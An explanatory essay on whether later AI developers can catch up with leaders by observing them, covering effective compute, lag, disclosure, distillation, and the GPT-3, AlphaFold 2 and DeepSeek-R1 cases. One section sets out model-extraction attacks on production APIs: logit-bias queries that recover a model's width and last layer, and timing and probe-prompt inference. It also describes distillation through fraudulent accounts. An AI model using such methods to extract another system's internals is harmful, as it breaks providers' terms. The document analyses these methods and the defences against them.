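# Whether a later AI developer can catch up with or surpass the leader by observing it

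## The question and the terms it needs

When a company releases an artificial intelligence (AI) system more capable than any before it, its competitors can use the system as customers, read what the company publishes about it, and train their own models on the text it produces. How much this helps a later developer is an open question in the study of AI competition. The *leader* is the developer whose best system is the most capable at a given time. A *follower* is a developer whose best system is less capable and which can observe the leader. Most of the evidence comes from Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) following US companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

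The question has two parts, which may have different answers. *Catching up* means reaching the leader's current level, and *surpassing* means going beyond it. Copying can help with catching up, because there is already something to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI development, makes the same distinction for companies with about a tenth of their rivals' computing power. Such a company can invent better methods faster than its rivals, replicate their methods, or train on their models' outputs, but only invention gives it a chance at the lead. The essay adds that catching up still makes it easier to overtake later, since a company near the frontier needs less progress from its own ideas.

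Forecasters took up this question long before today's models existed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning one sufficient for complete world domination. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises his argument that the answer depends on the size of the gap between the first project and the next, which the spread of ideas between projects helps to narrow. Leaders now act as if observation were a real threat. Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluation group, access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what the group had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

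### How developers make a large model

A large AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter. The network's design, called its *architecture*, determines what each layer computes and how information passes from one layer to the next. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input most relevant to the task. Engineers choose the architecture, and training sets the weights.

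The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the process into stages. Developers first collect data, mostly from the internet, and clean it, which takes a lot of human labour. In the next stage, *pre-training*, the model works through billions or trillions of examples (with text, it predicts what comes next), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The usual measure of the model's performance is the *loss*, which quantifies prediction error. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a measure of how well the model can compress the information in text. *Compute* is the arithmetic work that the chips do. More compute allows developers to train a bigger network on more data.

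*Post-training* turns the pre-trained model into something people can use. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then apply *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the model can make very many attempts with little human marking, and more compute allows more attempts. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, but reinforcement learning and the generation of artificial training data can now take a substantial amount too. More compute also increases capability after training has ended, because "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and longer working tends to solve harder problems.

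A developer learns which architecture, data and rewards to use by running experiments before the final training run, and these experiments cost more than the final run does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on compute for research and development with the cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs took 9.6% of about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024. The shares were 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The rest went on trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, other research and unreleased models.

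These shares give a rough ceiling on what observation could save. A follower that knew every answer in advance, and needed only the final run, would pay about a tenth of what OpenAI paid. Real followers are far from that position. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier should be able to skip many experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. Of the two followers, only MiniMax fits the prediction, and its figure depends on an uncertain estimate for its Hailuo video models. Without them, its share could be as low as 12%. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, but both followers still spent more than three quarters of their research compute on something other than final runs.

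Knowing a result is also different from being able to use it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of making a frontier model into research and engineering, which means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. A follower that learns what the leader's research found still has to do all the engineering.

### Effective compute

Two developers with the same chips can get very different models out of them if one has better methods. *Effective compute* combines the two inputs in one number:

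E = C × e

Here C is compute, counted in arithmetic operations, and e is the efficiency of the methods, measured against a reference set of methods with e = 1. If e = 4, a training run achieves what would have taken four times the compute with the reference methods. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an early version of this comparison, between the compute used to train the models of 2018 and the compute needed to scale up the methods of 2012 to the same capabilities.

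Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and methods four times as efficient as the reference methods, while a follower has 10 units and only the reference methods.

| | C | e | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Follower with the reference methods | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Follower with all of the leader's methods | 10 | 4 | 40 |

The leader begins 40 times ahead. If the follower learns everything about the leader's methods, the leader is still 10 times ahead because it has 10 times the compute. To draw level, the follower would need e = 40, or methods ten times as efficient as the leader's, and to surpass the leader it would need a higher e. If the two had equal compute, a follower that knew all the leader's methods would need only one good idea that the leader lacked to move ahead, and it would stay ahead until the leader copied that idea.

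The letter e covers much more than architecture. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different combinations of publicly known training recipes and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, while better recipes, including architecture, cut it by a factor of 3.7. On these numbers, a follower that copied the leader's network exactly but trained it on older data would have missed the larger share of the gain. The proportions may differ at the frontier, because the largest runs in the study used 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of what went into OpenAI's GPT-4.

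The value of e also depends on the scale of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from a new method as a function of scale, f(C), where training with the new method on C/f(C) operations matches training with the old method on C operations. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network handles each input. It might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A follower limited to small runs could therefore copy such a method perfectly and gain almost nothing. The table above favors the follower because it assumes that the leader's methods work equally well on a tenth of the compute.

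Using a single e for both halves of the question creates another problem. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that methods may improve faster at reducing the cost of existing capabilities than at producing new ones, and that effective compute combines the two kinds of improvement. A follower that reaches last year's level at a tenth of the cost has shown that it can catch up efficiently, but not that it could produce next year's level with the same savings. *GATE* still uses effective compute as a useful abstraction, and the measure does distinguish chips from methods.

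Developers usually improve efficiency by running more experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In that model, a follower with the leader's research staff but a tenth of its research compute would improve its methods at about 35% of the leader's pace, because 0.1^0.45 ≈ 0.35. The exponents are a modelling choice, and nobody has measured them well. Still, they show why a follower would want *spillovers*, the economists' term for knowledge that reaches a rival without the rival paying for the research behind it. A spillover raises the follower's e without the follower having to run the experiments itself.

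### Lag and capability gap

One developer can be "behind" another in two senses. The *lag* is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. The *capability gap* is the difference in capability between them at one moment, on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

A follower's lag in time can shrink while its gap in capability grows. If the leader's score rises by 8 points a year, a follower six months behind trails by 4 points. If the leader then speeds up to 15 points a year and the follower cuts its lag to four months, the gap grows to 5 points. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, which would have nearly doubled the gap for a follower whose lag stayed the same. The scores are also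 fairly imprecise. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range spans more than five months of progress at 15 points a year, so a change of a month or two in a measured lag may not be real.

Followers would eventually match the leader's past performance even if they never observed its systems. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this the access effect. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of pre-training performance had halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a follower using the same publicly known methods, with compute fixed at a tenth of what the leader used for a given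 model, would match that model about 27 months after the leader built it. A growing budget or faster progress would shorten the wait.

By then the leader has advanced further, because the same improvements let it do more with its larger budget. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. In their basic model, the follower always reaches the leader's earlier level but never overtakes the leader. The exception is a task with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where classifiers had passed 99% accuracy by the early 2000s and additional compute barely improved the leader's results.

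That model starts by assuming that every developer gets new methods at the same time, then relaxes this assumption. The change is justified because leaders don't always publish their methods. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Once leaders stop publishing, a follower's e depends on what it can work out for itself or learn from others.

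### Observation and other ways of gaining on a leader

Observation covers what a follower can learn or take from the leader's public activity. A follower can read the leader's papers and technical reports, study how its products behave, examine any weights it has released, and learn that something is possible. Observation also includes *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs, because a paying customer can collect outputs. Distillation needs an existing "teacher" model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, but that it can spread capabilities quickly, even from closed models.

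A follower may also gain ground by means other than observation. It can hire the leader's staff, who bring methods and probably also a memory of what failed. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that efficiency improvements already spread mainly through people changing employers. But staff can also move from followers to the leader, and the richest companies can pay the most. A follower that steals a model's weights gets the finished product without the compute or research that went into it, but it does not get the data, training code or experience needed to build a successor. A follower that buys the same chips as the leader, rents them through a cloud service or has them smuggled past export controls increases C but leaves e unchanged.

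So a shrinking lag is weak evidence that observation works unless one can rule out these other causes, and companies disclose little that would help. The line between observation and leaks is also not always clear. Epoch AI counts gossip among researchers as one way methods spread. Gossip can be a rumour that anyone in the field could have heard, which is close to observation, or a trade secret that an employee passes to a friend at another company, which is a leak.

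## What a follower can observe and what a leader can hide

A follower that relies on observation alone can use anything the leader announces, sells or publishes. It learns the least when the leader reveals only that a capability exists. The follower then knows that the research direction can work, which makes spending on it easier to justify, but it learns nothing about the method or the cost.

Demonstrations and benchmark scores give the follower a target. They show which tasks the leader's model can do, how long an input it accepts and, over several releases, where the leader has put its effort. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A follower therefore can't tell how much of a high score comes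 from skill and how much from training on similar questions.

### Price, speed and size

Followers can partly infer a model's size from its price and speed. Generating each token (a word or a piece of one) requires a calculation using the network's weights, so a larger network usually costs more to serve and responds more slowly. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, was much faster than the original GPT-4 and far cheaper than GPT-4's $60 per million output tokens. Epoch AI, in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, combined these facts with a model of what it costs to run chips and concluded that GPT-4o was probably much smaller than GPT-4. This gave followers a useful hint that progress did not always require a bigger network.

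Such estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or more, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), because an outsider doesn't know which chips the leader uses or how many requests it processes together. The price also includes a profit margin. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition pushes its price towards its cost, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) points out that closed models face less of it. *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* (Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti) still found that price rises with size among models whose size is public.

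Li estimates size in another way, by asking a model about obscure facts. Unlike the answer to a logic puzzle, the year a small museum opened can't be worked out by reasoning, so a model has to store it. Earlier experiments suggest that networks store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity and tested 93 open-weight models of known size. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, so a closed model's score gives an estimate of its size. The margin of error is about a factor of three either way, so an estimate of 2 trillion parameters would mean anything from about 700 billion to 6 trillion.

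An early version of Li's paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, found that the scoring rule inflated small models' scores and that about a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems substantially lowered the estimates for leading models. Li has since dropped the scoring rule, removed 89 questions and replaced the single figures for closed models with ranges.

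*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) sets a lower bound on a model's size by testing how well the model continues well-known texts. The bounds rose sharply between generations for some developers and stayed under a ceiling for others. A follower could use them to see which leaders are still building bigger networks, but not whether that was a good decision.

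### Papers, system cards and answers

Leaders also publish papers and *system cards*, which describe how a developer tested a model and what risks it found. These documents cover testing much better than how the model was built. In the index by Wan and colleagues, training data and training compute, which a follower would want to know about, were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

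The average score in that index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues changed the questions and graded some companies for the first time, which may explain part of the fall. But some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

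Leaders can also read what followers publish. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, described two changes to the transformer in papers before using both in its July 2026 model, Kimi K3. One reduces the memory that attention needs for long inputs, and the other lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. Epoch AI considers this two-way flow of ideas a reason to doubt that copying helps followers much more than leaders.

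The leader's answers to queries contain far more information than its documents. A follower can collect millions of answers to use as training material and to study for clues about how the leader trained its model. Li compared the wrong answers that models give about rare facts, and found that models with shared weights tend to make the same mistakes, while separately trained models make different ones. A follower could use this test to judge whether a leader's new release came from a fresh pre-training run or from further training of an older model. Answers show only the behavior that training produced, not the data and rewards behind it.

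### Inferring the design from the interface

Customers' programs reach a model through an application programming interface (API). Until 2024, the APIs of two leaders, OpenAI and Google, could return some of the model's internal numbers along with its answer. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that these numbers were enough to reconstruct one part of the network.

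Their method relies on how a language model chooses each token. The network first condenses everything it has read into a list of h numbers, where h is the *hidden dimension*, or width, of the network. The last layer multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights, W, to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

scores = W × (list of h numbers)

The vocabulary is much larger than the list. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Each prompt produces 32,000 scores, but the scores can vary in only h independent ways. Once an outsider has collected the scores for about h prompts, every new set is a combination of earlier sets. Counting the independent sets gives h. The same calculation gives W, apart from a change of coordinates that the outsider cannot determine from the scores.

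The APIs returned only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, but they also let customers raise the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues pushed different tokens to the top in turn until they had every token's score. With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models. For less than $20, they recovered the whole last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, whose widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. Extracting the last layers of those two would have cost an estimated $2,000 and $8,000.

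A follower would have gained little from this. The width hints at a model's total size, but the last layer is a small part of the network. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had extracted. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) offers an explanation based on a toy network, in which quite different lower layers produced identical outputs. In one example, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a table could change without affecting the output, because the inputs never used them. If large models behave the same way, which Khilar has not proved, no number of queries would recover their lower layers.

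OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. By October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still returned token probabilities, and only for a few models, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025).

In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated what an outsider can still learn if the API returns only the probability of the token it produced. They sent models strange prompts of emoji or characters from scripts such as Braille, which made the models' next-token predictions very uncertain. They repeated each prompt until they had a set of tokens that every prompt had produced, and estimated each model's width much as Carlini and colleagues had done. They also timed how long each model took to begin its answer, because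 a deeper network takes longer to process a long prompt.

On 32 open-weight models, the estimates of width were wrong by 23% on average. Given an accurate width, the estimates of depth and parameter count were wrong by about 53% for models above 3 billion parameters. The method also needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. At Moonshot's July 2026 prices for Kimi K3 ($3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens), that many tokens would cost between $600,000 and $3 million. This is a lot to pay for a rough description of a network's shape, and Li's questions give a rougher one for very little money. A provider can block the method entirely by returning only text, because the timing step needs the estimate of width, which can't be made from text alone.

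### Downloadable weights and what stays hidden

A leader that releases a model's weights reveals most of its design. Anyone who downloads the model gets its exact size and architecture, because it won't run without them. A follower can then examine the model's internal workings, train it further and generate as much output as it likes without the leader noticing.

A model's weights are the result of training and contain no readable record of it. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes how Moonshot, when it announced K3, explained the architecture and promised to release the weights but did not disclose the training data or methods. Moonshot said it had trained K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, and attributed this to the new architecture together with better training and data recipes. A follower with the weights would get the gain from the architecture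 but would have to guess at the recipes. Other companies that release weights vary widely in how much they disclose. In the transparency index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are more influential, averaged 30.

Developers often don't disclose training data or reward design (the choice of tasks for reinforcement learning and the rules for scoring them), even when they release a model's weights. A follower can see that a model has become good at fixing software, for example, but not know which training tasks made it so. This gap is serious if improvements in data help more than improvements in architecture, as they did in Patel and Han's experiments.

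The leader's failed experiments may be the most expensive thing for a follower to miss. Developers spend more on experiments than on final training runs, and outsiders see mostly the options that won. A follower that copies the winning design doesn't know which alternatives the leader ruled out, so it may have to rule them out again as soon as it changes anything. Outsiders also can't see unreleased models, so every estimate of the lag is uncertain.

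### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considers what would happen if developers hid much less. By openness he mainly means releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas freely. He argues that this would make the race closer. Developers differ in capability partly because they know different things, and if they all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data. In the formula E = C × e, openness brings developers' values of e closer together, except for the part that comes from private data, and does not change C.

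Bostrom gives two reasons why the gap would not close at once. Copying an idea takes time and effort even when the idea is free, so its originator has a temporary monopoly. Companies also do original research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the skill they need to keep up with the state of the art. A follower that gave up its own to save money would probably become worse at using the leader's research.

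Openness could also help a follower to surpass the leader, depending on whether ideas or compute are scarce. Under complete secrecy, each group must make every discovery itself, so Bostrom expects a group's chance of winning to grow faster than its size. With full openness, the winner may be whoever adds one last insight to a shared stock of ideas, so a small group's chance is roughly proportional to its size. But if compute is scarce, openness helps whoever can afford the most compute. A field in which experiments use most of the research compute looks closer to the case where compute is scarce.

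Bostrom's main concern is safety. Suppose that a developer needs six more months to make a finished system controllable. A leader with a two-year head start can take those six months and stay ahead, but a leader with a two-month head start would fall behind a less careful rival if it waited. Close followers also make it harder for a leader to adopt any safety measure that slows its system down. In favor of openness, Bostrom argues that it would make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. He calls his conclusions tentative.

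Bostrom also suggests that a project could start open and close later, since whatever it publishes early would probably have spread by the final stage anyway. Leading developers have roughly done this. When he wrote, researchers at Google and Facebook regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and OpenAI had made openness part of its brand. He warned that if a company can reverse its policy of openness, the policy is not a credible promise to share the results.

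### What leaders do to hide more, and what it costs

The simplest way for a leader to hide its work is to publish less, but Bostrom thought this would make hiring harder because researchers build their reputations by publishing. Leaders can compensate with higher pay. Epoch AI estimates that early-career research salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, though secrecy is surely not the only reason.

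A leader can also alter what its API returns, but this makes the API less useful to customers. Carlini and colleagues noted that removing customers' control over token scores would stop their attack, but that developers used this control for legitimate purposes, such as forcing a model's output to meet set constraints. Adding random noise to the scores also makes the model less useful, and it may not hide much. In Khilar's toy network, noise as large as the scores made the recovered weights less accurate, but the width was still easy to read. Carlini and colleagues hid the width of GPT-2 Small more successfully by adding fake dimensions to its last layer, which made the width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768.

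Withholding token probabilities also makes outside scrutiny harder. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* describes a way to identify which model produced a given output, even if the developer never meant to mark it. Investigators could use this to trace misuse, but only if the API returns probabilities.

These changes protect the model's design. Making its answers less useful for training is harder, because it risks making them less useful to paying customers, who, like followers, want correct and complete answers.

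Hiding the model's reasoning avoids some of this problem, since many customers need only the final answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025 that some companies hid their models' reasoning because of distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, and that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract has fallen by the same proportion.

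This is the most direct evidence that a countermeasure works, but it comes from Anthropic, which sells the model and calls the evidence early. The reduction is also in *suspected* extraction, as Abdullahi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*. If a follower switched to accounts that Anthropic had not noticed, suspected extraction would fall even if actual extraction did not.

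Even a true 90% reduction in the tokens a follower can collect might not be enough to prevent distillation. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, and that about 4 billion are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 model into a smaller one. By that standard, a 90% cut would still leave more than enough, at 10 billion tokens, while a 99% cut would leave too few, at 1 billion. Hiding the model's reasoning also means that customers can't check how it reached an answer, and neither can outside researchers who study whether its reasoning is sound.

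*Restricting customers* has worked poorly when followers were willing to lie. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of the company's regional restrictions (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user could match. Followers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale describes as harder to stop than direct attacks (*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

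A leader can go further and sell only to approved customers. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers approved by the Trump administration, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. These limits arose from the US government's concern about cyberattacks and had little to do with followers, but they illustrate the drawbacks of restricting access. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that a government directive had barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and a second model, Fable 5. Anthropic responded by taking both models offline, which suggests it had no quick way to separate foreign users from everyone else.

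Fable 5 was unavailable for at least two weeks. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) quotes the security expert Alex Stamos, who said he had reviewed research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. Customers who lose access can turn to a follower. Kimi K3, which came out the next month, scored 57 to Fable 5's 60 on a combined index of benchmarks and cost about a third as much per task.

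*Delaying release* keeps a model's answers from everyone, and whether it helps the leader depends on how much the follower relies on observation. Suppose a follower would match a new model six months after its release by studying it, or eight months after its completion by independent research. A leader that releases the model at once sells it without competition for six months. If the leader waits three months, independent research becomes the faster route, and the follower catches up in month eight. The delay lengthens the lag from six months to eight, but the leader loses three months of sales and sells without competition for only five. Delay slows the follower even less if another leader releases a similar model in the meantime, because the follower can study that one.

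If the leader keeps its best model internal, followers can't collect the model's answers. Epoch AI lists this among the things that could stop followers from keeping up through distillation. It does not prevent leaks or stop staff from moving to other developers. The leader gives up all direct revenue from the model but can still use it in its own research.

This last policy limits outside scrutiny the most, because independent researchers cannot test a model without access to it. Bostrom's distinction between kinds of openness suggests a compromise: a developer could disclose what its systems can do and what it plans to do with them, but keep the code and methods secret. METR's assessment of Anthropic's internal research was an attempt at something similar, though Anthropic's redactions limited what the public could learn from it.

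## Rebuilding a capability once it is known to be possible

A developer that tries something new may spend heavily on research and get nothing for it. Once a leader has shown that it works, a follower no longer runs that risk and can often rule out some approaches, which saves money even if the leader never explains its method.

Suppose there are ten plausible ways to build a new capability, but only one works. Testing each one costs one unit, and the final training run costs three. A leader that tests them in random order could need anywhere from one to ten tests. On average it needs 5.5, so it spends 8.5 units in all. If a follower can use the leader's announcements, prices and outputs to rule out eight of the ten, it expects to need 1.5 tests and spend 4.5 units. That is 47% less than the leader spends, but the follower still has to pay for the final run, which is two thirds of its total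 cost.

The follower saves more if the leader spends a larger share of its budget on search. If the final run is only 10% of the leader's costs, roughly as at OpenAI in 2024, the same narrowing would save about 65%. This assumes that all the other spending is search, but some of it goes to things a follower also needs, such as synthetic data.

Knowing that a capability is possible can change a follower's decision even if it doesn't rule out any approach. Suppose the capability is worth 15 units, but there is only an even chance that one of the ten approaches works. A developer willing to test all ten expects to spend 7.75 units on tests, since it pays for 5.5 on average if one works and for 10 if none does. It also expects to spend 1.5 units on the final run, which it needs only half the time. The total expected cost is 9.25 units and the expected value is 7.5, so the developer expects to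 lose 1.75. After a leader has succeeded, the same search and final run cost 8.5 units on average and are certain to produce the capability. A company that rejected the project before would now approve it, provided that being second doesn't make the capability worth much less.

Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954. Three cases give some idea of how strong the effect is in AI.

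### GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, examines how other developers built similar models. Alphabet's DeepMind finished training a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 was published. Meta published the first successful deliberate replication, OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3.

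DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips they needed to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* concludes that they had not realized how useful such models would be, or how predictably language models improve with scale. Its best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both companies' work by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. DeepMind had started to scale up its language models before GPT-3 came out, but one of its researchers, Geoffrey Irving, told Cottier that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

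Cottier couldn't separate the effect of OpenAI's paper from the effects of inside knowledge and the excitement that followed, so observation may explain only part of the six months. The excitement grew most when people began posting on Twitter what they had done with GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. A leader that publishes a paper but doesn't sell access to its model might therefore motivate its rivals less.

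Of Meta's 23 months, the project itself took an estimated 78 days, including 33 days of training. By the time it began, better public software and newer chips had made the work easier. OpenAI had described GPT-3 but had not released its tools for spreading such a large training run over many chips. An extended version of NVIDIA's Megatron-LM code filled that gap in 2021. Meta's chips were a newer generation than OpenAI's and up to six times as efficient for this work.

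Cottier estimates that the final training run cost OpenAI $12 million for GPT-3 and Meta $1.7 million for OPT. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) puts the model's carbon footprint at a seventh of GPT-3's. Better chips probably explain most of the fall in cost, which would mean that Meta saved more by waiting for better hardware than by observing OpenAI. The engineering was still hard, and the team published a logbook of its infrastructure problems that later developers could use.

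EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3. It had read the same papers and received free compute from the cloud company CoreWeave, but it produced only a weaker model with 20 billion parameters. Rethink Priorities ranks compute as the main obstacle to building models like GPT-3, followed by engineering experience. To some extent, a follower can substitute one for the other. Cottier estimates that a team of about four people with two years' combined experience training fairly large models could have replicated GPT-3 by 2022 if they had $10 million for compute. With $2 million, Cottier estimates that only the top three to seven labs could have done it, because there was so little room for failed runs.

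### AlphaFold 2

In late 2020, DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, but at first gave only an outline of the method. According to Epoch AI, outsiders knew that AlphaFold 2 applied attention to sets of related protein sequences, that a single trained network turned sequences into a shape, and that one part of the network handled a shape the same way however it was rotated. They did not know the exact architecture, the measure of error DeepMind used in training, or its other training methods.

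*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) described RoseTTAFold, a system that a group led from the University of Washington had built from DeepMind's outline. Epoch AI counts it as a near-reproduction within seven months. DeepMind did not publish its full method until 15 July 2021, the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper, so the group had to work out the missing details itself.

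On the proteins from a 2020 prediction contest, RoseTTAFold's structures scored an average of 80.3% for similarity to the real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The missing details may explain this gap, but so may the difference in compute. RoseTTAFold used about 1.4×10^21 operations, and AlphaFold 2 used about twice as many. An academic group could afford either amount far more easily than it could afford GPT-3, which took more than 10^23 operations, so the case provides little evidence about followers that know what to build but can't pay for it.

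### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. It said that o1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but it hid the reasoning from users and kept the training method secret. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, on 20 January 2025. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 "essentially replicates" what OpenAI had done. DeepSeek reported scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six.

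DeepSeek still had to discover which kind of reinforcement learning worked, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two failed attempts. The first used a "process reward model", a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. It was good at picking the best of several finished answers, but in large-scale training the benefit didn't justify the extra compute. The second used Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo had used to explore possible moves in Go. A text can continue in far more ways than a board game can, and the search relied at every step on another model's judgement of which continuation was promising.

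The method that worked was simpler. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* explains that the model wrote a group of answers to each question, probably 64. A program then scored the answers, and training made those above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek had developed this technique in earlier work. It published its failures along with its success, which also spared followers some of the search, though an approach that failed for DeepSeek might work for another developer.

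Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4×10^24 operations to train and o1 about 4×10^25. The o1 figure is a guess, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training added little. If the tenfold difference is real, most of it probably comes from DeepSeek's own work on R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than from observing o1. Pre-training V3 took about 3×10^24 operations, which is most of R1's total. The first round of reasoning training took only about 6×10^23 and cost around $1 million. V3 needed relatively little compute because DeepSeek had made its architecture and engineering more efficient during 2024, before it could observe o1.

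The new capability was also unusually cheap to copy. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes OpenAI's improvement to a new training method rather than a lot more compute. A follower with a strong base model therefore needed little more than the idea. Amodei pointed out that companies were still spending so little on this kind of training that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He expected that several companies could make good reasoning models only until the leaders scaled up their spending. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter limits on chip exports to China, but Epoch AI's cost estimate supports his claim that this stage was cheap. R1 soon made copying even cheaper, because others could train smaller models on its outputs.

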